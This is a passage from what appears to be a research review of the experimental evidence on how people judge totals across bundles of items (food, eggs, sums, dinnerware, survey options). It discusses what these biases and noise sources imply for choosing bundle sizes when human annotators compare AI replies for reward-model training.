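People in the egg experiment stopped improving after the practice trials, despite the feedback. To check whether they had failed to understand the task, Lunn and colleagues repeated it with 24 research staff, mostly economists, at a national research institute. For each person, the number of features stayed the same across three sessions, held at least a week apart. The staff were somewhat more precise than the original participants and improved between the first and second sessions, but not reliably after that. Before the last run, the experimenters offered a surprise prize for the largest improvement. The staff slowed down considerably but became no more precise. This makes it less likely that a bonus for accuracy would have made the people choosing foods more accurate.

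In a further experiment with 24 people, every relevant feature indicated the same price, so if an egg's size indicated €400, its texture did too. Each additional feature therefore gave people more evidence of the same value. They were more precise with three or four such features than with one or two, but four were no better than three, and the improvement was far smaller than it could have been if their errors in judging each feature were independent. People also underestimated cheap eggs and overestimated expensive ones more strongly as features were added.

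Extra items that agreed made people slightly more accurate at judging eggs but less accurate at choosing foods. The people judging eggs had unlimited time, got feedback after every answer, and could win a prize. Also, features of an egg can't clash as foods can. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered, though the result with the surprise prize suggests that money didn't. The lack of time pressure and the lack of clashes seem most important, and both also apply to an annotator comparing replies to unrelated prompts with no deadline.

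### Sums as options

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) offered students a choice among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. The students had no time limit and could, in principle, have worked out every amount exactly. They received the amounts they had picked in two randomly drawn rounds. The table shows how often they failed to pick the largest amount, over 657 choices by 22 students.

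| Number of options | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% |
| 20 | 22% | 56% |
| 40 | 29% | 65% |

The length of a sum corresponds to bundle size, n, and the number of options corresponds to K. Caplin and colleagues used the same sets of amounts for short and long sums, so longer sums took more work to add up but didn't change the differences in value between options. Adding options didn't narrow the average gap between the top two either. For the distribution they drew from, the best option is worth about $4 more than the second best on average, whether there are 10 options or 40. When the options were plain numbers instead of sums, students made practically no mistakes.

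Caplin and colleagues reject arithmetic mistakes as the explanation. They paid another 76 students for whichever option was selected at a random moment, which gave the students a reason to keep their favourite option so far selected at all times. If students often miscalculated, they would often have switched to an option worth less. But for almost 70% of them, over 90% of their switches were consistent with always moving to an equal or better option. Caplin and colleagues also fitted a model in which students look at everything and make errors. The fitted errors were implausibly large, and the model still predicted better performance than students achieved when there were many long sums.

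Most students instead seem to have checked one option at a time and stopped when they found one that was good enough, a strategy called satisficing. Long sums therefore made them less accurate mainly by discouraging them from examining every option. Some students worked from the top of the screen down and did badly when the best options were at the bottom.

This is better evidence about ranking many bundles than about comparing two. With only two bundles, stopping after the first good one would mean ignoring the other entirely, though an annotator could still read only part of each.

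### Surveys that vary the number of features

Transport planners and political scientists often run choice surveys, in which people choose between descriptions of options, such as a cheap slow journey and an expensive fast one. Nobody knows the right answer for any respondent, so researchers can't count mistakes. They estimate the amount of random error from how well a fitted rule predicts the choices. In its simplest form, for two options, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula with weighted features:

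$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(w_1 \Delta_1 + \dots + w_m \Delta_m)}}$$

where each Δ is the difference between A and B on one feature and each w is the weight that people give that feature. The variance of the random error in the comparison is π²/(3β²), so halving β quadruples it.

Researchers can't separate β from the weights within one survey, because the formula contains only their products. But they can compare β between two versions of a survey if they assume the weights are the same in both. Suppose short descriptions give fitted values of −0.10 for each extra minute of travel and −0.50 for each extra dollar, and long descriptions give −0.06 and −0.30. Both values shrink to 60% with long descriptions, so β does too, and the error variance is 2.8 times as large. The ratio of the two values stays the same, so people will pay 20 cents to save a minute at either length.

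Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, used a model of this kind for choices that involved travel times and costs. They varied the number of options, the number of features, the number of values each feature could take, the range of those values, and the number of choices each person made. All five affected the error variance, but they found no systematic effect on how much people would pay to save time. If the same held for bundles of replies, large bundles would give noisier, but not systematically different, answers about how many small improvements make up for a medical error, and a designer could offset the noise by collecting more answers.

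Other surveys are less reassuring. In *Identifying the Influence of Stated Choice Design Dimensionality on Willingness to Pay*, Hensher (2004) found that commuters in Sydney valued travel time more highly on average when the survey gave them more to process. In the example above, the fitted values with long descriptions might be −0.09 and −0.30, which would put the price of a minute at 30 cents. A change in β can't produce that change in the price. If the new price is wrong, collecting more answers would only estimate it more precisely. In *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz (1999) included a measure of complexity in models of several sets of choices and concluded that leaving it out significantly biases the estimates of what people want.

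Political scientists have asked how many features a description can have before people stop reading it properly. Adding features can change even a careful reader's answers. If a description of a politician omits their party, people may guess it from the politician's view on taxes, and that view will seem to matter less once the party is included. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, in *Beyond the breaking point*, tried to exclude such guessing when they studied choices between hypothetical US Senate candidates and between hotel rooms. They ran a preliminary study to find features that people regarded as unrelated to the core ones, and used these as filler to lengthen the descriptions. The estimated effects of the core features were generally stable, and Bansak and colleagues report only relatively modest increases in satisficing with large numbers of features.

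That is the most encouraging result for large bundles in this group, but the stable effects of the core features don't show that people combined all the features. A respondent who picks out the two or three features they care about and ignores the filler will give stable answers at any length. Picking them out is easy when each feature is a labelled line such as "price per night", but hard when an annotator has to read a whole reply to find out which parts matter.

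In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, people made up to 30 choices each, and satisficing increased slightly but detectably. This suggests that annotators can answer a fair number of questions before their care declines much, but it doesn't show how long each question can be.

### The value of a group at a glance

The results so far suggest that combining values is slow and error-prone, yet people can pick up something about a group's value almost immediately. In *Fleeting Impressions of Economic Value via Summary Statistical Representations*, Yamanashi Leib, Chang and colleagues (2020) briefly showed people sets of consumer products and found that people were sensitive to each set's average value even when they couldn't remember every product in it.

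These results contradict each other less than they seem to. People are sensitive to the average if their judgements rise and fall with it, and even very imprecise judgements can do that. The people choosing foods also did well when the differences were large, even with eight pictures in three seconds. Yamanashi Leib and colleagues show that people can form a useful impression of a bundle without remembering all of it, so an annotator who can't recall reply 12 may still have taken it into account. But people know roughly what a toaster costs as soon as they see it, whereas they have to read a reply to know how good it is.

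The table compares these results. The surveys have no correct answers, so the table's last column gives what the researchers measured instead.

| Task | Sizes | What happened at larger sizes | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between groups of foods | 2 or 4 foods per group | Slower, less accurate choices, although the summed gap doubled | The chooser's own ratings |
| Judging an egg against a price, with features that each add value | 1 to 4 features | Just noticeable difference rose from 12% to 40% of the price range | Value set by a formula |
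| Judging an egg whose features all point to the same price | 1 to 4 features | Slightly better precision with three or four features | Value set by a formula |
| Finding the largest of several sums | 3 or 7 operations, 10 to 40 options | Failures rose from 7% to 24% with 10 options and from 29% to 65% with 40 | Exact dollar amounts |
| Choosing in surveys about travel times and costs | Varying numbers of features, options and questions | Error variance changed; the value of time changed in one study but not systematically in another | None; fit to a choice model |
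| Choosing candidates or hotel rooms | Up to large numbers of features | Modest increase in satisficing | None; stability of the core estimates |
| Glancing at sets of products | Sets that people couldn't fully remember | Judgements still followed the average value | Average value of the products |

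## Systematic errors in judging totals

Collecting more answers reduces noise but not bias. If each annotator has a 45% chance of picking the better of two bundles, a majority vote of 101 independent annotators picks the better bundle about 16% of the time.

Experiments have found that people judging totals sometimes average when they should add, neglect the number of items, give too much weight to the most recent items, or compare bundles item by item in a way that distorts the total. Most of these errors shrink under particular conditions, some of which the designer of an annotation task can create.

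### Averaging instead of adding

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale in a shop where dinnerware sets normally cost $30 to $60. One set had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set had seven more intact pieces, and a buyer could throw the broken ones away. Some students saw only one set and stated the most they would pay for it, while others saw both.

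| Average offer | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Among students who saw only one set, those shown the larger set offered 29% less than those shown the smaller one. If an intact piece counts as 1 and a broken piece as 0, the larger set's total is 29% higher and its average is 23% lower. Like the average, the offers were lower for the larger set, and by a larger percentage.

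Hsee argues that people who judge an option on its own rely on whatever is easy to evaluate. Students can easily tell that broken saucers are bad, but few know whether 31 pieces is a lot. In an earlier experiment, people judging a single job candidate would pay more to hire a programmer with excellent grades and ten completed programs than one with mediocre grades and seventy programs. They could recognize a good grade but didn't know how many programs a good candidate should have written.

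Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Hsee found the same pattern with ice cream, which has no separate items to average. People offered $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup, but $1.66 for 8 ounces in a large cup that wasn't full. They seem to have compared the ice cream with the size of the cup, just as they compared the intact pieces with the size of the set. Hsee expects the error to fade among people who know what the amount is worth, such as ice-cream sellers, and when both options look equally good relative to their container or set, such as two overflowing cups.

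### Judging bundles alone or side by side

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes separate evaluation, where people see one option, from joint evaluation, where they see several together. In joint evaluation, people can compare the options directly, so they can see that 31 intact pieces are more than 24. A bundle question is a joint evaluation. Asking annotators to score each bundle out of ten and then comparing the scores is closer to separate evaluation, and would make the dinnerware error more likely.

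Students who saw both sets put their offers in the right order, but perhaps not the right distance apart. They offered $1.24 per piece for the smaller set, but only $2.33 more in total for the larger one, or 33 cents for each additional intact piece. Those pieces were six cups and one saucer, which may be worth less than plates, so part of this discount could be reasonable. Still, a side-by-side layout may not be enough for a designer who wants to know how much better one bundle is.

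Other researchers repeated three of Hsee's four studies in a preregistered replication, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023). *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a SIPS conference talk on the replication, reports results from 403 participants. In separate evaluation, the advantage of the smaller dinnerware set was 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. For ice cream, it was 0.32, compared with 0.74. The replication found weaker support for Hsee's finding that people value the larger option more when they see both, so the evidence that joint evaluation corrects the error is weaker than the evidence that people make it in separate evaluation.

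Hsee also doubts that joint evaluation is always the better guide. A critic who compares two versions of a novel may recommend the one that readers, who will see only one version, would enjoy less. Chatbot users also usually see only one model's replies. If total value means user satisfaction, a side-by-side comparison may draw annotators' attention to differences that users would not notice. If total value means something like medical accuracy, noticing more differences is an advantage.

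### Sports cards and grapes

Hsee's students answered hypothetical questions, but in 2002 the economist John List found the same reversal among people bidding their own money at a sports memorabilia market. Alevy, List and Adamowicz repeated the test at a card show in Florida (*How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, 2010). One bundle held ten baseball cards with a book value of about $15. The other held the same ten cards plus three in poor condition, for a total of about $18. As in Cross and colleagues' experiment, the rules rewarded honest bids.

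In List's study, ordinary collectors who saw only one bundle bid significantly more for the ten cards than for the thirteen, while those who saw both bid more for the thirteen. Professional dealers who saw only one bundle made a milder version of the error, and their bids for the two sizes did not differ reliably. This fits Hsee's prediction that the error weakens among people who can judge the amount directly.

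A poor item could also give buyers a legitimate reason to doubt the rest of a bundle. A buyer who sees seven broken saucers might suspect hairline cracks in the plates. Alevy and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the card results, because an independent grader had certified every card in List's original test. Bidders had the same information about quality in both conditions, yet they bid more for the thirteen cards when they saw the ten-card bundle alongside.

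One terrible AI reply may justify marking down a whole bundle if annotators are choosing a model for future use, because it is evidence about replies they haven't seen. If they are judging only the total value of the replies in front of them, the terrible reply should lower their rating only by as much as it lowers that total. Designers should tell annotators which of these judgments to make.

Rhesus monkeys seem to make the dinnerware error even when both options are in view. In *When Less Is More* (Kralik, Xu and colleagues, 2012), three monkeys chose between a grape alone and a grape with a piece of vegetable. They readily ate the vegetable on its own, but in the first 20 trials of each of the first two sessions, they chose the grape alone between 75% and 95% of the time. One monkey lost this preference by the third session. Another switched to the combination about two thirds of the way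 through each session, apparently because it had eaten enough grapes.

Time offers another explanation. In an earlier study that Kralik and colleagues describe, chimpanzees preferred banana alone to banana with apple when a new trial began as soon as they finished eating. When they had to wait at least three minutes between trials, they chose the combination. Skipping the apple had brought the next piece of banana sooner. The monkeys' trials also followed one another as they finished eating, at average intervals of 14 to 29 seconds after a grape and 21 to 49 seconds after a grape with vegetable. Choosing the grape alone therefore gave them more grapes per minute, which makes this weaker evidence of averaging than it first appears. (Kralik and colleagues found the same preference in a field experiment with different foods.)

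An annotator who judges bundles by their average instead of their total can only put two bundles in the wrong order if they differ in size. For example, ten replies worth 8 points each have a total of 80 and an average of 8. Adding five replies worth 5 points each raises the total to 105 but lowers the average to 7, so the annotator will prefer the smaller bundle.

When two models answer the same list of prompts, their answers form bundles of equal size, unless the conversations differ in length or a model refuses some prompts. A single reply can also act as a bundle. An annotator may prefer a reply with ten strong points to one with the same ten and five weaker ones. A reward model that adds up scores would then be trained on judgments that reflect the average value of the points instead of their total.

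### Insensitivity to number

Economists who survey people about public goods often find that respondents offer to pay about as much for a small programme as for a large one, a pattern called insensitivity to scope. One possible explanation is that people picture a typical member of the set, such as one polluted lake, and respond to that. Kralik and colleagues suggest that averaging may be part of this broader strategy of using an average, a prototype or a stereotype to represent a whole group. If so, adding items of the same quality would not change the offer, and adding items of lower quality would reduce it.

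Researchers disagree about how to explain respondents' insensitivity. Alevy and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 1992 paper by Kahneman and Knetsch, which argues that respondents can't put an economic value on such goods or are expressing a general attitude. Alevy and colleagues instead look for the cause in how people take in information, drawing on Kahneman's Nobel lecture, which proposes that people notice changes more easily than absolute amounts. Someone who sees only one programme has no change to notice and falls back on a quick impression.

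Showing respondents a second programme should help if the number is merely hard to interpret, but no layout will produce a meaningful amount if they have only a general attitude. Studies that have compared the two formats don't settle this, because some find higher values when people see one good alone and others when they see several. Boxall and colleagues, whose 1996 study Alevy and colleagues cite, found much higher values for a good on its own. They thought people had forgotten about its substitutes, which is a different problem from ignoring the number.

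Comparing the sum of people's offers for the parts of a programme with their offer for the whole gives a rough measure of insensitivity. Suppose a programme has four equally valuable parts. If people offer as much for any one part as for the whole, their offers for the parts will total four times their offer for the whole. In the river and lake survey described earlier, the offers for the parts totalled about three times the offer for the whole. If the parts were equally valuable, this would mean that people offered only about a third more for the whole than for a quarter of it.

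Whitehead's objections to that survey still apply, and substitution could explain some of the shortfall. The shortfall is much smaller for small bundles of familiar goods. Cross and colleagues' participants bid only 11% to 25% less for a pair than twice the bid for one item, so they clearly responded to the number of items, at least between one and two.

Bundle questions about rare failures depend on annotators responding to much larger numbers. In the medical example, where each better-written reply gains 0.2 points and the error loses 100, annotators should switch to preferring the better-written replies once there are more than 500 of them. If the perceived total of these small gains grows only with the square root of their number, annotators will switch only after 250,000, since 0.2 × √250,000 = 100. An annotator who pictures one typical better-written reply, however many there are, will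 never switch.

The designer might then conclude that no amount of good writing can compensate for a medical error, when in fact the annotator ignored the number of gains. Equal bundle sizes don't prevent this, because the annotator can still ignore how many prompts each model wins. Showing the same annotator the versions with ten and a hundred gains together might help, because the numbers would then be easy to compare, as they were for students who saw both dinnerware sets.

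### Order in time

Several of the number experiments above found that people give later items more weight. Mezzadri and Woodford, in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, a 2026 preprint, allow for this by multiplying the contribution of item t in a sequence of T items by

$$e^{-k(T-t)}$$

If k is zero, all items count equally. If k is 0.22, each item counts about 80% as much as the one after it. If k is negative, earlier items count more than later ones.

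This makes the annotator's answer depend on when the designer asks for it. Suppose model A is better by 6 points on the first prompt and model B is better by 1 point on each of the next five, so A's total is 1 point higher. With k at 0.22, A's early lead shrinks to about 2 points by the end, while B's five leads together count for about 3.4, so the annotator picks B. If the designer had asked after the third prompt, the annotator would have picked A, by about 3.8 to 1.8. The annotator would also have picked A if the designer had shown the six prompts in reverse order.

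If all annotators read the prompts in the original order, they would agree on the wrong answer, and adding more annotators would not fix it. If each annotator reads them in a different random order, every prompt has the same chance of coming last. The average perceived gap is then proportional to the true gap, and the order bias becomes noise, which more annotators can reduce. Shuffling works for unrelated prompts but not for the turns of a conversation, because a later reply makes sense only after the earlier ones.

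According to the peak–end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. Shuffling the replies would give each one an equal chance of coming last, but an annotator who followed this rule would still ignore most of the ordinary replies.

### Comparing item against item

With perfect arithmetic, keeping a running tally of paired items gives the same answer as totaling each bundle separately. Mezzadri and Woodford tested which method people use by changing only how the items were paired.

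In one study, 112 people saw seven pairs of numbers, one pair every 0.5 or 0.9 seconds, and were paid according to how accurately they picked the sequence with the higher average. Each sequence contained one number from each of seven bands that together covered the range from 12 to 88. In one condition, both numbers in a pair came from the same band. In another, each number in the first sequence was paired with a number from the next band up in the second, except that the top band was paired with the bottom one. If the bands were equally wide, the second sequence led by about 11 points on six pairs and trailed by about 65 on the seventh. A further condition shifted the pairing by two bands.

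People chose correctly 74% of the time when the paired numbers were close, but only 52% to 53% with either kind of shifted pairing. The sets of numbers, and therefore the totals, were the same in all conditions. Someone who judged each sequence separately would have been equally accurate in every condition, even if they exaggerated large numbers as Spitzer and colleagues describe. So people must have been comparing the numbers in pairs. The faster speed doesn't explain the errors, since accuracy was 63% at half a second per pair and 64% at 0.9 seconds.

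The result is worrying because a sequence with six small leads and one large deficit resembles the cases where bundle questions are needed, in which many small gains must be weighed against one serious failure. The experiment was harder than the medical example in one respect, because the totals were close. If the numbers were spread evenly within their bands, the totals typically differed by only about 10 points, far less than the largest difference within a sequence. But the experiment also shows that keeping a running tally may reduce noise and still give the wrong answer if annotators misjudge how much each difference should count.

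Mezzadri and Woodford consider two explanations, which have different consequences for a designer. In one, larger differences within a pair create more noise, but the perceived total is right on average, so additional annotators would help. In the other, people distort each difference before adding it, so a difference of d points counts as d raised to a power c. If c is 1, they add correctly. Large differences count for too little if c is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. When c is zero, the person only counts how many pairs each side wins.

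In the medical example, the error is 500 times as large as each gain in writing quality, so the gains outweigh the error once there are more than 500^c of them.

| Exponent (c) | How the annotator combines differences | Better-written replies needed to outweigh the medical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Counts wins | 2 |
| 0.5 | Gives large differences too little weight | 23 |
| 1 | Adds correctly | 501 |
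| 1.5 | Gives large differences too much weight | About 11,200 |

A modest distortion could therefore change the designer's estimate of the tradeoff more than twentyfold. Collecting more answers from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

When Mezzadri and Woodford fitted models to each person, a model with distorted differences and constant noise was best for 55% to 60% of people, one in which only the noise varied was best for 30% to 40%, and one with neither feature was best for fewer than 10%. Selective integration, in which people give less weight to the lower number in a pair, was best for nobody, although earlier researchers had proposed it for similar tasks. Models that combined distortion and variable noise predicted accuracy best overall.

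People differed mainly in the exponent. After excluding six people who did badly on easy trials, Mezzadri and Woodford sorted the remaining 106 into two groups by their patterns of answers. Many of the 54 people in one group had exponents slightly above 1, while all 52 in the other had exponents below 1, and some of those 52 came close to just counting wins. A panel with both types of annotator might produce a reasonable average by luck, but a different panel could give a different answer.

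The distortion does the least harm when paired items are close in value, as they were in the condition where people were right 74% of the time. An experimenter can choose which numbers to pair, but the prompt determines which AI replies are paired, because the natural comparison is between two replies to the same question.

### Which rule people follow when ranking budgets

Any exponent other than 1 is a mistake when people judge totals of numbers, but it could be a preference when they judge outcomes they care about. The Israeli participants in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* could have compared budgets by the plain sum of their deviations from the ideal, as in the earlier example. Another rule squares each deviation before adding, which is like an exponent of 2, so one deviation of 20 points counts as much as four of 10.

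One poll used ten pairs of budgets on which the squaring rule and the plain sum disagreed. Of 64 participants, 22 always chose as the squaring rule predicts, and 2 always chose as the plain sum predicts. When the plain sum was tested against a rule based only on the worst-served purpose, 22 of 68 participants always followed the plain sum and 4 always followed the other rule. In a separate poll, people showed no overall tendency to favour budgets that met the ideal amount for more purposes. The people who ranked budgets were therefore more like Mezzadri and Woodford's group with exponents above 1 than like the people who counted wins.

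Most people didn't follow any of the tested rules closely. Across ten polls that each compared two of five rules, only 42% of participants answered all ten questions in line with one of the two rules. Over half remained inconsistent even when the researchers allowed choices that scored up to 15% worse on the rule's own measure, so near ties don't explain the inconsistency. Participants also cared about which purpose gained or lost. Only 8 of 73 were fully consistent in treating all purposes alike, and only 3 of 61 in treating an increase and an equally large cut alike.

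People did much better when one budget was at least as close to their ideal on every purpose and closer on at least one. Of 87 participants, 66 chose that budget every time. All these figures exclude participants who failed an attention check, more than a third of the total, even though passing only required choosing their own ideal budget over another.

The researchers also tested whether people judge two yearly budgets by adding up the value of each. They set one year's budget to differ from the participant's ideal. For the other year, participants chose between their ideal and a budget that would bring the two-year average back to it. About two thirds of the 39 participants consistently chose the ideal, as they would if they judged each year separately and added the results. The rest may have been balancing the two years instead of adding their values.

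In another poll, limited to people who didn't balance the years, participants chose between one large departure from their ideal budget and two smaller ones. For someone whose ideal is 30/30/40, one option might be the ideal in the first year and 10/40/50 in the second, and the other might be 20/40/40 and then 20/30/50. The deviations add up to 40 points in both options. Among the 44 of 88 participants who answered fairly consistently, 73% of choices favoured the two smaller departures. When the question was about a city's budget instead of the nation's, preferences were about evenly split.

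The researchers suggest that people may tolerate large shortfalls more readily in a city's budget because less seems to be at stake. If so, people give large deviations extra weight partly because they care about the consequences. An annotator who gives a dangerous medical reply more weight than its rating implies may do so for the same reason.

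## Choosing the size, contents and layout of the bundles

A designer choosing a bundle size needs to know how much they will learn from each answer and how much annotator time it will cost. Comparing two bundles of 50 replies may take most of an hour. That is worth paying for if the designer learns as much from the answer as from 50 comparisons of single pairs, or if it settles a question that single pairs can't.

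### What one answer is worth

Suppose that, before asking, the designer thinks either bundle is equally likely to be the better one. A perfectly reliable answer then gives one bit of information, and a coin toss gives none. An answer with accuracy p gives

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is about 0.39 at 85%, 0.19 at 75% and 0.07 at 65%. Information therefore drops much faster than accuracy does. If annotators are right 65% of the time, it takes a majority vote of eleven independent ones to be right 85% of the time. If they are right 75% of the time, a vote of three nearly gets there, at 84%.

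The formula assumes that annotators err equally often whichever bundle is better, and that all pairs are equally hard. If half the pairs are obvious and annotators guess on the rest, accuracy is still 75%, but an answer gives half a bit on average, as long as the designer can tell which pairs are obvious.

When noise is per item and bundles are filled at random, accuracy is the same at every bundle size. At 75% accuracy, an answer gives 0.19 bits whether each bundle holds one reply or sixteen, but at a minute per pair of replies, the larger comparison takes sixteen minutes instead of one. Its 0.19 bits are also about two sets of sixteen replies rather than two individual replies. That may suit someone who only has to choose between two models, but someone training a reward model needs to know what the answer implies about the individual replies.

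### What an answer reveals about item scores

Suppose the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula with sensitivity β, applied to the difference between the two totals. If the score of one reply rises by a small amount δ, the probability of choosing its bundle rises by βp(1−p)δ, where p is now the probability of choosing that bundle. Statisticians measure how much an answer reveals about a score by squaring this slope and dividing by the variance of the answer, which is p(1−p). The result is called the Fisher information, and here it is β²p(1−p) for each item. The two bundles contain 2n items, so the information about all of them is

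$$2n\beta^2 p(1-p) \approx \frac{n\beta^2}{2} \quad \text{when } p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When an annotator is nearly indifferent between two bundles, the information in one answer grows as nβ². Whether larger bundles are worthwhile depends on how fast β, which is inversely proportional to the noise in the perceived gap, falls as n grows. The table sets the value for single items to 1 and assumes that reading time is proportional to n.

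| Main source of noise | How β changes | Information per answer, n = 1 / 4 / 16 | Information per minute, n = 1 / 4 / 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response itself | Stays constant | 1 / 4 / 16 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Each item, independently | Falls as 1/√n | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.25 / 0.06 |
| Proportional to the total | Falls as 1/n | 1 / 0.25 / 0.06 | 1 / 0.06 / 0.004 |

With independent noise on each item, larger bundles provide no more information per answer and less per minute. With proportional noise, they provide less information both per answer and per minute. If most of the noise arises when the annotator responds, larger bundles provide more information per answer. They then also provide more per minute if part of the time spent on each question is fixed, such as the time to read the instructions.

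These results assume that value is additive, that the designer reshuffles the items into many different bundles, and that the bundles are nearly tied. Reshuffling is necessary because a single answer constrains only the difference between two totals. If β stays constant and the designer fills the bundles at random, the typical gap between totals grows until most answers are predictable, and the information per answer then grows only as √n.

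Real annotators probably have both response noise and item noise. Let the response noise have variance c² and the noise on each item have variance σ², so that the noise in the gap has variance c² + 2σ²n. Let each question take a fixed time t₀ plus a time t₁ for each pair of items. Writing a = c²/2σ² and b = t₀/t₁, the information per minute is proportional to

$$\frac{n}{(a+n)(b+n)}$$

which is highest at n = √(ab). For chatbot replies, b is small. If the fixed cost is 15 seconds and a pair of replies takes a minute, b is 0.25, and bundles of four are best only if a is 64. The response noise would then have a standard deviation about eleven times the error on a single reply, which seems unlikely. For video, b can be large. If a viewer needs two seconds to understand the scene and a tenth of a second for each further pair of frames, b is 20, and with a also at 20 the best clip has 20 frames.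 Noise that grows faster than √n would make the best size smaller in both cases.

### Choosing pairs by how close they are

Near ties are the most informative about scores, even though an answer with 50% accuracy gives no information about which bundle is better. If a careful annotator chooses each of two bundles half the time, the designer learns that the bundles' totals are almost equal, which is precise information about the scores.

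Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, build a pairing rule on this idea. They approximate the information in a comparison by p(1−p), using current estimates of the scores, and choose the pairs with the highest values. In simulations with 100 items, their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform it.

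That rule is unsuitable for choosing between bundle sizes, because noisier answers have probabilities closer to 50%, which makes p(1−p) highest for the largest and most confusing bundles. The full expression, nβ²p(1−p), corrects for this but requires an estimate of β at each size.

### Clip lengths and clusters of states

The oldest evidence on bundle size in AI training comes from Christiano and colleagues, who found in 2017 that longer video clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. With short clips, people spent a while understanding the situation, but beyond a certain length their judging time rose roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range, which is close to the length the formula above gives when b is large. Contractors answered the average question in three to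 five seconds.

The paper gives no figures for this remark, and its plotted comparison between clips and single frames used simulated answers. We also can't learn much about the noise from the remark, because the frames of a clip aren't independent items. A robot that is falling over in one frame is usually still falling in the next, so the gap between two clips grows faster than the gap between two random bundles. Longer clips also provide context, which Christiano and colleagues say often made Atari clips easier to compare.

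In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), researchers varied clip length using computer-generated preferences and concluded that longer clips seem to give information that covers more steps but is harder to use. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse the tradeoff for a fixed amount of viewing. In their model, a viewer judges both what happens in a clip and how well the agent will do afterwards, and may misjudge the second part by up to ν. If the viewer can watch N steps in total, in clips of L steps each, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating an agent's value is at most

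$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step it is delayed. Longer clips raise the first term because fewer fit in the viewing budget, but they lower the second because the misjudged future is further away. With γ at 0.95, the second term falls from 81% of ν at five steps to 14% at forty. In simulations with a running robot, the best clip length rose as the viewing budget grew, as the formula predicts.

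Assmus and colleagues also trained a language model to write less toxic text, using comparisons of either whole passages or single sentences, with the same total amount of text. As the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments), training on sentences reduced toxicity faster, while training on whole passages became slower. A toxicity classifier made all the choices, so the result doesn't reflect human fatigue or confusion. The task also favours small items, because toxicity is easy to locate in a single sentence, unlike a contradiction between two paragraphs.

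Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), by contrast, used very large bundles in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*. They displayed 2,000 states of a simulated robot as points on a map, with similar states close together. A person draws a loop around each of several clusters and ranks them. The program then treats every state in a higher-ranked cluster as better than every state in a lower-ranked one, so ranking four clusters of 50 states yields 15,000 comparisons. On one task, 1,330 seconds of this labelling matched the results of 3,345 seconds spent comparing single states. On another, 1,800 seconds matched the results of 12,489.

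These savings are less relevant to bundles of replies than they seem, because the person picks clusters in which all the states are about equally good, and can judge a cluster by looking at a few states without adding anything up. In the medical example, inferring that every reply in the preferred bundle is better would be wrong for two prompts out of three. Zhang and colleagues also used simulated people for most of their results, and compared their method with judgements of single frames, which Christiano and colleagues had already found to be much less useful than clips. Still, the study suggests that filling a large bundle with items of the same kind would make it easy to judge.

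### Long outputs and sets of images

More recent studies with human annotators show how long reading and comparing texts takes. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each read 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, and individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. At the overall median, two bundles of 50 such stories would take more than four hours. Summaries take less time. *Compare without Despair* (2024) paid raters for about four minutes to read a news article or dialogue and judge five pairs of summaries of it.

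Annotators skip text even when they compare only two outputs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read before choosing and found that they covered somewhat under 60% of the words. Coverage was practically the same whether two annotators agreed or disagreed, so skimming may do little harm on ordinary pairs of outputs. But annotators focused on very different words. Even when two annotators agreed, both had focused on only about 16% of the words that either had focused on. One annotator could therefore miss a serious error in a single sentence that another catches, and several annotators reading the same bundle will find more such errors than one annotator reading it several times.

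People also use length as a guide to quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared whole outputs of different quality levels and agreed with the majority of the other annotators 66.2% of the time. They picked the better output more often than chance, but by one estimate, length could account for about two thirds of that advantage. Two bundles with the same number of replies can differ greatly in total length, so a designer should check whether annotators are simply choosing the longer one.

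*Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) is the largest human study of actual bundles. It showed people two grids of eight images, each made by a different system from the same prompt, and asked which designer's sketches they would rather present to colleagues. Three people judged each of 4,500 pairs of grids. Each judgment took 106 seconds on average, or under seven seconds per image. All three people gave the same verdict (left, right or equal) on 63.5% of pairs for prompts based on ordinary photo captions, and on 45.8% for prompts that real users had typed. Raters had also compared eight images with eight in the earlier *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022).

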